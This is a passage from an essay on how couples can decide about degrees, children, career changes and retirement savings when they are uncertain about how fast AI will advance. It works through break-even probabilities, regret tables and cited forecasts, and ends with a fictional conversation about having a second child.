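The two are equal when 30 = 60*p*, so the break-even probability is 50%. The degree is better below that, and the job is better above it.

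There is a shortcut for any two options. Call the degree's lead under slow change *S* (here 100 − 70 = 30) and the job's lead under fast change *F* (50 − 20 = 30). The options tie when *S* × (1 − *p*) = *F* × *p*, which gives:

*p* = *S* / (*S* + *F*)

With these scores, that is 30 / 60, or 50% again. If one option scores higher under both kinds of change, there is no break-even point, and the couple can choose it without discussing AI.

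Priya puts the chance of fast change at 20% and Tom puts it at 40%. Both figures are below 50%, so both of them should prefer the degree despite disagreeing about the forecast. If Tom's figure were 60%, he would prefer the job by 58 to 52, and they would disagree about which to choose.

They could then look for another option before returning to the argument. Suppose Priya could take the degree part-time while working, and they score this option at 90 if change is slow and 45 if it is fast.

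| Option | Slow change | Fast change | Priya, at 20% | Tom, at 40% | Tom, at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time degree | 100 | 20 | 84 | 68 | 52 |
| Job now | 70 | 50 | 66 | 62 | 58 |
| Part-time degree | 90 | 45 | 81 | 72 | 63 |

At 60%, the part-time degree is Tom's best option, and Priya gives up only 3 points by accepting it. It would also be his best option at 40%, when they had seemed to agree on the full-time degree. By the shortcut, the part-time degree beats the other two for anyone who puts the chance of fast change between about 29% and 80%. They should therefore list every option they can think of before they compare forecasts.

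### Options that hold up under every forecast

The part-time degree is a robust option, meaning one that does acceptably well under every forecast the couple takes seriously, though it isn't the best choice under either kind of change. Kalra and colleagues use the term regret for the gap between an option's score and the best option's score in the same future. The full-time degree scores 30 points below the job if change is fast, and the job scores 30 points below the full-time degree if change is slow. The part-time degree's regret is never more than 10 points, which the couple can work out without any probabilities.

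A robust choice usually means giving up some of what a riskier one would gain if things went well. Kalra and colleagues compare a crop that gives a steady yield in any weather with one that yields more in normal years but fails in other years. A farmer with savings or insurance might reasonably plant the second. Priya might likewise take the full-time degree if her parents could support her through a few bad years, since that would make the worst outcome less bad.

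Kalra and colleagues list several ways to make a decision more robust, and some of them suit household decisions. A couple can favor choices they can undo, such as renting in a new city before buying there. They can make shorter commitments, since forecasts are less accurate further into the future. They can also add a safety margin where it takes little money or effort. Copenhagen's water managers planned new drains for 70% more run-off than they had at the time, because bigger pipes cost little at the design stage and a great deal later. Priya might do something similar by asking the employer, before she turns the job down, whether she could apply again next year.

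### When waiting is worth it

Waiting helps only if news could arrive in time to change the choice. Suppose Tom's figure is 60%, the part-time course doesn't exist, and Priya can defer her place for a year. Tom expects to move to either 80% or 40% by next spring, and thinks the two are equally likely. At 80% he would choose the job, which would score 54, and at 40% the degree, which would score 68. The average is 61, against 58 for taking the job now, so by his reckoning the news is worth 3 points. If losing the year would lower their score by more than that, they shouldn't wait.

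If the part-time course is available, the same news has no value to him, because he would be content with the course whatever he learned. At 40% it beats both other options, and at 80% it ties with the job. Priya also has no reason to wait if she is choosing between the full-time degree and the job and expects her 20% to move only to 10% or 30%. There is also no reason to wait for news that would arrive after the place has gone.

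People often wait for information that wouldn't change their decision. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of those told that they had passed, 54% bought it, as did 57% of those told that they had failed. Of those who didn't yet know their result, only 32% bought it, and 61% paid a $5 fee to keep the offer open until they found out. Tversky and Shafir's explanation is that students who passed had a good reason to go (to celebrate) and students who failed had a different one (to recover), but students who didn't know their result had neither.

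A couple might want to move closer to her parents whether or not AI changes everything soon, either to have time with them if it does or to help them as they age if it doesn't. The couple can move now, without waiting to learn which will happen.

When waiting isn't worth it, the couple can still plan to reconsider. The planners of London's flood defences, one of the cases in the World Bank paper, keep measuring the sea level and revisit their strategy every five to ten years. If the water rises faster than they expected, they bring the next decision forward. Priya and Tom could write, "We'll look at this again on 1 September 2028, or sooner if employers in this field cut their graduate hiring by half." Either of them can then raise the subject on that date without seeming to reopen an old quarrel.

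### Where the method fails

The scores are invented, and they matter as much as the forecasts. If Priya would enjoy her studies enough to raise the degree's score under fast change from 20 to 35, the break-even probability would rise from 50% to 67%, and Tom, at 60%, would agree with her. Governments have the same difficulty even with far better data. Kalra and colleagues show that the estimated benefit of a $20 billion flood barrier for New Orleans could be $1.3 billion or $46 billion, depending on reasonable assumptions about storms, damage and the value of future money. A couple can test their answer by changing each score by ten or fifteen points. If the answer changes, the decision is close, and they can let a small preference settle it.

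The probabilities are unreliable too. American economists' 90% ranges for growth missed the actual figure in six years out of 18, about three times as often as they should have, even though the economists were forecasting a familiar quantity only one year ahead.

Some values don't belong on the same scale as money or job prospects. A man who promised his dying father that he would look after his mother may feel that no number of points could justify leaving the country. He can treat the promise as a condition, rule out every option that breaks it, and score the rest.

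Suppose that Tom's 60% for fast change includes a 20% chance that AI kills everyone. The degree and the job end the same way in those futures, so that 20% gives him no reason to prefer either. That leaves a 40% chance of fast change that people survive and a 40% chance of slow change. Those are even odds, which is the break-even point, so he no longer has a case for the job, even though he has become more frightened. The arithmetic is correct, but it can feel absurd because the outcome he fears most has no influence on the choice. He and Priya can still consider how they would like to spend the years before it, and Priya may prefer lectures to an office. The calculation changes if one option could make the catastrophe less likely, as some people argue that working on AI safety could.

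The method can also give one partner a more respectable way to pressure the other. If Tom reads about AI every day and Priya doesn't, he may define fast change, supply the probability and correct her scores. She may go along because she can't out-argue him. The Ottawa form includes a question for both people about whether anyone involved is pressuring them. Each partner should answer it alone before they discuss it, and both should write down their scores before showing them to each other. Tom's reading may make him a better judge of AI, but not of whether Priya would enjoy the degree.

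### How far AI should change a life plan

Priya and Tom treat AI as one consideration in one decision. Some people who expect advanced AI soon think it should change much more than that. Raemon's 2018 LessWrong post *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)* reports the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch's advice that anyone with three years of savings should quit their job, study AI full-time, work out what needs doing and do it. Raemon found this a little extreme, but thought that people who believe the world may end or change for ever within their lifetime should perhaps do things that feel extreme.

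Raemon added many conditions. The person needed comfortable savings and had to be good at studying alone, and the advice made most sense for someone with no comparably important plans. The study might take six months to two years. Raemon had once spent three years growing steadily more miserable because the world seemed to be burning, and ended the post by calling the next ten or twenty years "a marathon, not a sprint".

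A common counterargument is that the danger is too small to reorganise a life around. It starts from a respected estimate, such as the 10% chance Ord once gave of an existential catastrophe from AI this century. Long-range forecasts have a poor record and gloomy ones spread easily, so a cautious person might divide that by five and get 2%. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1%, and people respond to that risk by wearing seatbelts but still have children.

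The comparison is useful for someone who has gone from thinking "it might happen" to thinking "we're all doomed". But dividing by five is arbitrary, and recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. The argument also doesn't help anyone who still believes the risk is 30% after hearing it. And it deals only with death, whereas AI could make Priya's degree worthless without killing anyone.

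Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion without assuming the risk is small. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), he argues that a normal life is worth living even for someone who thinks catastrophe is likely and fairly near. A normal future could still happen, and being unprepared for it causes stress long before it arrives. He thinks living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month and then feels empty. He also warns that people who have staked everything on a forecast find it hard to admit a mistake. He suggests that people who want to prepare stay flexible, and says almost all the special precautions he knows of would have been a good idea anyway.

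In her essay on emergencies, Salamon asks how long an emergency will last and how well people know what to do about it. Skipping sleep makes sense for a problem that must be solved in five hours, but not for one that will take a year. Working brutal hours makes sense for someone who knows that the next mortgage payment will save her home. With AI, Salamon could imagine the most dangerous period coming within a couple of years or after more than thirty, and she thought nobody had a reliable plan. She therefore wanted most people to build skills, friendships and health that would be useful in many situations. She was especially wary of people shelving their deepest personal goals, though she called this her hardest opinion to justify.

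Several replies challenged her argument. Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to treating AI and daily life as separate worlds, since parents who want their children to grow up have an ordinary reason to care about extinction. He thought many people needed to hear the opposite, that they were asking too little of themselves. Ben Pace doubted that people spend their free time building useful abilities, since much of it goes to fun and status. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research suggested, without much confidence, that a high rate of burnout might be worth accepting, because some people are good enough to hire only if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week.

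Salamon told Shlegeris that she would agree if one project mattered above all others and its outcome would be settled within a year or two. But in 2009 she had told herself that she needed to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years, and in 2022 she was still needed. She told Bensinger that she had wanted a child around 2016 but decided to wait because she expected advanced AI soon and thought she could help make it safe. Friends she consulted thought her reasoning was sound. She later fell into what she called "a sort of bleached out depression". Bensinger said this moved him towards her view on having children. This is one person's account, and others may put off a goal without being harmed, but it shows that a plan can go badly even after careful checking.

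Forecasts have changed since 2022. Someone who now expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 can't rely on having decades, so the answer to Salamon's first question gives them less reason to live normally than it did then. The answer to her second question still gives them a reason to, unless they have found something specific that they can do well and that would help. Salamon said in 2022 that her conclusion depended more on the lack of a good plan than on dates.

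Another approach is to plan for the futures in which one's choices matter. A young Indian doctor answering the LessWrong question *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* expected AGI either to fix everything or to kill everyone, and thought personal plans would make no difference in either case. So the doctor planned for a slower future with a long stretch of unemployment, and ruled out any specialist training that would take more than ten years. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes fast change has only those two outcomes. People might survive but lose their jobs within a few years, and then their earlier choices would matter a great deal.

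Doubters sometimes suspect that people with alarming forecasts don't really believe them. CyrilB (2025), in *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?*, asked readers who thought they might die soon whether they were living that way. That's a fair question for anyone who claims to be certain, but behaviour is a poor guide to what everyone else believes, because the same choice can be right across a wide range of forecasts. Suppose Tom gives fast change a 40% chance, and a friend asks why he is helping to pay for a four-year degree. Tom can answer that if the only options are the degree and the job, his forecast would have to reach 50% before he favoured the job.

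## Children, education, work and savings: four decisions worked through

Priya's university gave her a deadline for her answer. A couple deciding whether to have a child has no formal deadline, but their age limits how long they can wait, and that limit is harder to move than Priya's. Saving is the easiest to postpone, since someone who puts nothing aside this year can start next year and lose fairly little.

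### How long a decision about a child can wait

The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, in *Having a Baby After Age 35*, puts the chance of getting pregnant in a single menstrual cycle at around 1 in 4 for healthy couples in their 20s and early 30s, and around 1 in 10 by age 40. By 45, pregnancy without treatment is unlikely. Men's fertility also declines, but less predictably. Ro's *The truth about fertility and pregnancy after 35* reports lower figures from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine: 1 in 5 at age 30 and less than 1 in 20 at 40.

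The two sets of figures differ most at 40. About 72% of couples would conceive within a year if their chance stayed at 1 in 10 every month, and 46% if it stayed at 1 in 20. The real figures would be lower, because some couples have a much smaller chance than the average. The College advises women over 35 to talk to a doctor after six months of trying, although fertility does not drop suddenly at that age.

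Freezing eggs can give people more time to have children, though less than many hope. Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, pooled results from 2014 to 2016 in its *Supplement to the 'Egg freezing in fertility treatment' report*. Each time a patient thawed eggs, the chance of a birth was 27% if she had frozen them before 35 and 13% if she had frozen them later. Newer results look better. London Women's Clinic, which sells the treatment, reported that about one in three women who thawed their eggs eventually had a baby, rising to 57% among those who had frozen them before 35. Medical Xpress (2024) described the results as comparable with ordinary IVF, after allowing for age and the number and quality of the eggs.

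These percentages cover only women who came back for their eggs, and very few do. Clare Ettinghausen, director of strategy at the regulator HFEA, warned in its *Few women return to their frozen eggs, European study suggests* that freezing is "not an insurance policy". Freezing is a reasonable way for a woman of 32 to delay having children, but a much weaker one at 38.

Suppose the woman from the dinner table is 38 and could wait until the end of 2028, when she will be 40. She forecasts a one in four chance that AI able to do nearly all computer work arrives by then, in which case she would at least know more about how it behaves. If it doesn't arrive, she will still expect it by the end of 2045, so waiting probably won't change her mind. Waiting would also lose her a good part of her remaining chance of pregnancy. A woman of 29 would lose far less of hers in two years, so she can reasonably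 wait if she is torn.

Published forecasts are a poor substitute for her own judgement here, because they change too quickly to plan a family around. After *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project pushed its date for superintelligence later, to about 2034, as eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported, and then moved its forecasts earlier again. A couple relying on these forecasts could have decided against having a child and then reversed that decision twice in under two years.

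People who ask whether to have children "given AI" are usually asking three questions at once: whether it would be fair to the child, whether they want to be parents in such a world, and whether parenthood would take them away from work that might prevent a disaster. The answers can differ, so it helps to consider each question separately.

### Whether it is fair to the child

Parents have faced this question before. Julia Wise, a mother who thinks transformative AI is becoming more likely, recalls in *Raising children on the eve of AI* that a friend's parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether it was all right to have a child when there might be a nuclear war. The priest said yes, and the friend was born.

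Wise thinks it is better to have a reasonably happy life cut short than never to be born. She believes most children are having a pretty good time by about the age of one, so even five or ten years would be worthwhile. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. Their answer is weak evidence, because it can only come from children who exist, and few would tell their mother they would rather not have been born.

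A reader of Nikola Jurkovic's essay *Mourning a life without AI* (2025) made the opposite case, arguing that although some children die of cancer at ten, nobody sets out to have a child they know will die that way. Another reader answered that a child who dies in a global catastrophe gets as many years as everyone else born that day, so she isn't deprived in the way a sick child is. I find this only partly convincing, because she would still lose as many years as the sick child.

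Other readers pointed out that about half of all children once died before the age of 15, so if a 50% risk were a good reason not to have children, hardly anyone should have had them before the industrial age. But those deaths were largely independent. Parents with four children, each with an even chance of surviving, would lose all four only about 6% of the time. An AI catastrophe would kill all the children at once, and probably the parents too.

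Wise's argument assumes, as she says herself, that the worst case is death and not a life of misery. If she is right that a short happy life is worth having, whether it is fair to have a child depends on the chance that the child lives and wishes she didn't, not on the chance of extinction. Suppose half of the wife's 20% is extinction and half is a permanent loss of human control. Only the second 10% could include such lives, and nobody knows how much of it would.

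Some people will still decide against having a child, perhaps because they think the prospect of a happy life is no reason to create someone, while the prospect of a miserable one is a reason not to. On that view, even a small chance of misery counts against having a child, and nothing about the child's own prospects counts in favour. But the same reasoning applied before anyone worried about AI, so someone who accepts it and would otherwise have had children should ask how AI changes their decision.

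### What the parents want

Jurkovic had hoped to raise a family in a world like today's but doesn't expect to. He thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years. He defines "having a family" as raising children from birth to about 18, so on his forecast he probably wouldn't have time to finish.

A reader called Nina replied that Jurkovic should have written "I don't want to raise a family because of AGI". She thought he had a better than 90% chance of raising children in a fairly normal way if he tried. But she put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at about 1%, so they mostly disagreed about the forecast. Her 1% is hard to reconcile with the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, even though superintelligence is a higher bar. She also argued, independently of the forecast, that parents have always raised children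 for a world unlike the one they grew up in. Jurkovic's grief is partly about losing the familiar version of parenthood, and someone who minds that less could share his forecast and still want a child.

Another reader asked Jurkovic why he didn't wait and have children after AI had made the world wonderful, if it did. His essay had said he didn't want to raise a family in a simulation of the old world, but the reader meant real children in the real, better world. Waiting is a possible plan for a man, though a gamble, but a woman of 38 would be relying on future medicine to reverse the decline in her fertility.

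The early years of parenthood take the most sleep, money and patience, and much of the reward comes later. That gives people who expect a catastrophe within two or three years a selfish but respectable reason not to have children. One mother on LessWrong had reasoned this way before her first child. A month after the birth, she suddenly felt that having the baby would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day, and she was expecting her second when she wrote. Parents who feel otherwise are less likely to say so in public, so her experience shows only that such a change of mind is possible.

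A new parent may also develop a new fear. A LessWrong moderator with a three-month-old daughter, commenting on Wise's essay, had not expected to be so troubled by wanting a good world for her and being unable to guarantee it. Someone who already lies awake over AI should take that seriously. They could ask themselves whether they would be glad to have spent the next five years with a small child if those turned out to be the only years they had together.

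Other people's choices about having children are less helpful than they seem. According to Vesti.bg, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who campaigns to stop the development of more powerful systems, has no children, partly because of what might happen if humans lose control. Liz Black, the writer who describes the danger as a quiet noise, had hesitated to have children because of climate change. She went ahead after finding a note in which her late mother had written that life is worth repeating.

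The heads of AI companies mostly favour having children. The directors of the documentary *The AI Doc* asked several of them about it. Lee reported in DigitalToday that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, thought it was a very good time to have children and might have another. Sam Altman said he wasn't worried about children growing up with AI, according to *The AI industry's biggest names have thoughts*, a digest of Business Insider's report. It would be awkward for either of them to say anything else on camera. Altman was preparing to become a father himself, which is better evidence that he means what he said, but he could still be wrong.

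### Time taken from work on AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has one child. He wrote on LessWrong that he doesn't have a second because his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2040 rose from 30% to more than 70%, and later rose further. He added that a lot depends on whether someone is working to reduce the risk and whether a child would substantially get in the way, as he thought it would in his case. Someone with the same forecast who doesn't work on reducing the risk, such as a dentist, wouldn't have that second reason.

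Wise thinks people who do such work can reasonably decide either that they are allowed a family even if their work suffers, or that the work matters more to them. She doubts that parenthood makes people more productive, especially mothers. She worries about a profession in which staying childless becomes a sign of dedication, because people would then feel pressure to prove themselves by giving up something they want. As a compromise, she suggests spending a lot of money on childcare.

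Not everyone in the field decides as Kokotajlo did. One person who had worked at MIRI for about four years, and considered themselves among the gloomiest forecasters, announced on LessWrong that they were having a child that year. An alignment researcher who wanted children wondered whether he could ask his future wife to do more of the housework for two years when AI reached its most critical stage, and felt selfish for thinking it. The arrangement might be fair if she agreed to it beforehand and it had a fixed end date. Without an end date, two years could easily become ten. Anna Salamon expected to work hard for five or ten years, and it became thirteen.

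### Telling a partner or a parent

In Business Today's *'Our child won't find work'* (2025), an anonymous 30-year-old woman describes how her 45-year-old husband, who works in finance, abruptly dropped their plan to have a child because he expected AI to leave the next generation without jobs. She thought that highly unlikely. He told her his conclusion before they had discussed the reasons, which left her arguing about Goldman Sachs reports. Nobody can check the story, but this problem is common.

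A better opening is "Would you want a child if AI weren't an issue?" Each of them should answer before either mentions a forecast. If he says no, they need to talk about that, and evidence about jobs won't help. If he says yes, she knows he is giving up something he wants, which makes it easier for her to be kind about a forecast she doesn't believe.

Avoiding the subject with a partner causes a different problem. One of Wise's readers wants children with his girlfriend but tries not to mention AI because a podcast about it made her very anxious. His silence is considerate if AI doesn't affect his decision, but if it is part of why he keeps suggesting they wait another year, she is entitled to know.

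Relatives need less explanation. When Jurkovic's relatives ask him about children, he sometimes tells them that by the time he would have had any, people may be growing them in vats. That answer is honest, but it probably ends the conversation. A mother hoping for grandchildren might learn more from "We haven't decided. I'm worried about what the world will be like, and I'm sad about it too."

### Education

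The real deadline for a course is the last day to accept, defer or withdraw without paying. That deadline is often less final than it looks. A student who pays by the year and starts a four-year degree in 2027 can leave in 2028, having lost one year's fees and time. Priya should find out whether she would get any qualification if she stopped halfway.

Jurkovic lists a long education among the choices that make much less sense if superintelligence arrives within ten years. Wise is more cautious. She compares today's parents to people in 1750 training their children as blacksmiths when factories were coming, but points out that stopping then would have been a mistake, because factories took so long to replace blacksmiths. She doesn't want to be a crackpot who leaves her children unprepared for a fairly normal future. Her own children go to the local public school, partly because the pandemic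 convinced her they wouldn't be happier out of it.

The length of a course matters less than people tend to assume. If we spread each period's chance in the wife's forecast evenly over its years, a four-year degree ending in mid-2031 has about a 41% chance of finishing after AI can do nearly all computer work. For ten years of medical training ending in mid-2037, the chance is about 59%, though a doctor also does plenty that isn't computer work. The six extra years add only 18 percentage points because she puts so much of the probability either very soon or very late.

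The evidence on young people's jobs is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain the fall in those jobs.

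Priya can't decide from these studies alone. A graduate who can't get one kind of job often takes another, so a 19% gap in employment doesn't mean she has a 19% chance of being unemployed. The studies compare occupations, but she is choosing between a degree and no degree, and the job she could start now might be just as exposed. They also describe 2026, and she would graduate in 2031. The French result suggests that the number of people working in a field can hold steady while employers stop taking beginners, so it would help her to ask the department how many of last year's graduates found work and how long it took them.

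If her parents are paying and don't share her worry, she can avoid a debate about superintelligence by asking, "Which of these courses would you still be glad I'd done if I never worked in the field?" They can answer from their own experience, and perhaps from that of friends who ended up working outside the field they studied.

### Work

An employer's deadline for accepting an offer is usually real, though employers will often extend it by a week if you ask. The deadline in "retrain before AI takes my job" is a forecast, and acting on it too early can leave you much worse off.

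Suppose an accountant could retrain as an electrician for $80,000 in fees and lost pay. If AI took her job and she had no other trade, she would lose $200,000 over the following years. Retraining now breaks even when the chance of losing her job is 40%, because 40% of $200,000 is $80,000. But she could keep working and retrain only if she loses her job. If that cut her total loss to $120,000, including the cost of training, retraining now would make sense only above a 67% chance. Waiting loses this advantage if thousands of other accountants apply for the same training places at the same time, which is the best argument for retraining early.

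The French figures are another reason for people already in work to hesitate before resigning to change fields. If employers are hiring fewer people while keeping existing staff, someone who resigns leaves a fairly protected job for an exposed one. The figures cover young people's hiring, so a 45-year-old can't rely on them much. An evening course, a part-time arrangement or a few months' expenses in savings would help her after a redundancy, whether or not AI caused it.

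Nobody has a reliable list of safe jobs. Wise's guess is that childcare may turn out to be one of the most human jobs, and one of her readers expects office work to disappear before manual work. Wise's friends suggest not building a child's self-image around a career, and that may be the better advice for adults too.

One of Jurkovic's readers told his wife to expect frequent job changes until jobs stop making sense as a concept. He found it freeing that the people close to him no longer dismissed him as crazy. A partner who thinks this prediction is crazy can still answer "If one of us lost our job in March, how long could we manage?", because people lost jobs long before AI. Answering that question leads the couple to discuss their savings.

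### Savings

Someone who saves $5,000 at the end of each year for ten years, and earns 4% a year after inflation, will have about $60,000. If she then adds nothing and leaves it for twenty more years, the $50,000 she put in will have grown to about $131,500 in today's money. Spread over a twenty-year retirement at the same rate of return, it pays about $9,700 a year.

Jurkovic lists retirement saving among the things that make less sense if superintelligence is near. The table shows what she would regret in four futures.

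| What happens | If she saved | If she didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Life carries on until she retires | She has $131,500 | She had $50,000 more to spend when younger and is $131,500 short |
| AI takes her job in ten years, and the state does little to help | She has $60,000 to live on | She has nothing to fall back on |
| AI kills everyone in ten years | She went without $50,000 of pleasures | She enjoyed them |
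| AI makes everyone rich | She went without them, and it hardly matters now | She enjoyed them |

Failing to save could be a much worse mistake than saving needlessly. Someone who saves needlessly has slightly cheaper holidays for ten years, while someone who doesn't save could be poor at 70, or at 45 with no job. A forecast of early AI is often a reason to save more, because it makes the outcome in the second row more likely, as well as the one in the third.

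This estimate leaves out the second row and assumes that savings are useless after fast change. It also counts a dollar spent at 40 as worth the same as a dollar spent at 70. Saving then comes out $81,500 ahead if life carries on and $50,000 behind if fast change comes, so the two choices break even when the probability of fast change is about 62%. The result is sensitive to the return. At 2% instead of 4%, she would end up with about $81,400, and the break-even probability would fall to 39%.

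She could also spend the money now and catch up later. To reach the same $131,500, she would have to save about $4,400 a year for the last twenty years, or $88,300 in all. If she is sure she can do that, the most she loses by waiting is $38,300, and the break-even is about 43%. But catching up requires a salary in her late forties and fifties, and she thinks AI may take that salary away.

She can save half the amount, which halves both regrets. She can also keep some of the money outside her pension, which she can't touch until 60, in case she loses her job at 45 and needs to pay rent. Any contribution that an employer matches is worth making first, because the match doubles her money on the day she pays it in.

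The only firm deadlines for saving are the end of a tax year and the closing date of a workplace scheme. Skipping the first $5,000 reduces the final sum by about $15,600, which is a real loss, but one a couple can absorb if they need a year to agree.

Wise says she is trying to be "more grasshopper, less ant", which for her family means more hugs, and more travel even when the children miss school. A worried partner who wants to live a little more like that should propose an amount, for example by asking, "Could we keep the pension going and spend $2,000 of the rest on seeing your sister?" Her husband can agree to that even if he expects to live to 95, whereas "There's no point saving" is likely to start an argument about whether the world will end.

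### A conversation about a second child

The woman from the dinner table is 38 and has a daughter. Her husband wants another baby, and they have promised each other they will decide by the end of the year.

"Before we get to AI," she says, "would you still want one if none of this were happening?"

"Yes. Would you?"

"Most days. Some days I remember the first winter and I'm relieved to have a reason not to."

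He laughs. "So is it AI or the sleep?"

"It's both. I think there's nearly a one in ten chance that a baby born next year wouldn't get to grow up, and I know you disagree."

"I'd say one in a thousand. But I don't want to spend tonight on that. If we had the baby and you were still this frightened, what would it be like for you?"

She thinks about it. "I don't know. I was frightened the whole time I was pregnant with her, and then she came and I was too busy. It might be like that, or it might be worse."

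"Would it help to wait and see what happens by 2028?"

"Not much. If nothing had happened, I'd still think it was coming. And I'd be forty." She turns her cup round. "What are you most afraid of?"

"That we don't, and then it's 2045 and everything's fine, and there's nobody in the other bedroom."

"I think about that one too."

"And I don't want you to say yes because I wore you down."

"I don't want you to say no because I scared you." She is quiet for a moment. "If we had a child, I'd need to be able to tell you I was frightened without you thinking I was sorry we'd had it."

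"I could do that. If we didn't, I'd need to be sad about it for a while, and I wouldn't want you to answer with a forecast."

"All right."

"Do you know what you want to do?"

"No. Do you?"

"I know what I want. I don't know what we should do."

"Saturday, then," she says. "My mother can take her for the afternoon. We'll each write it down before we say it."
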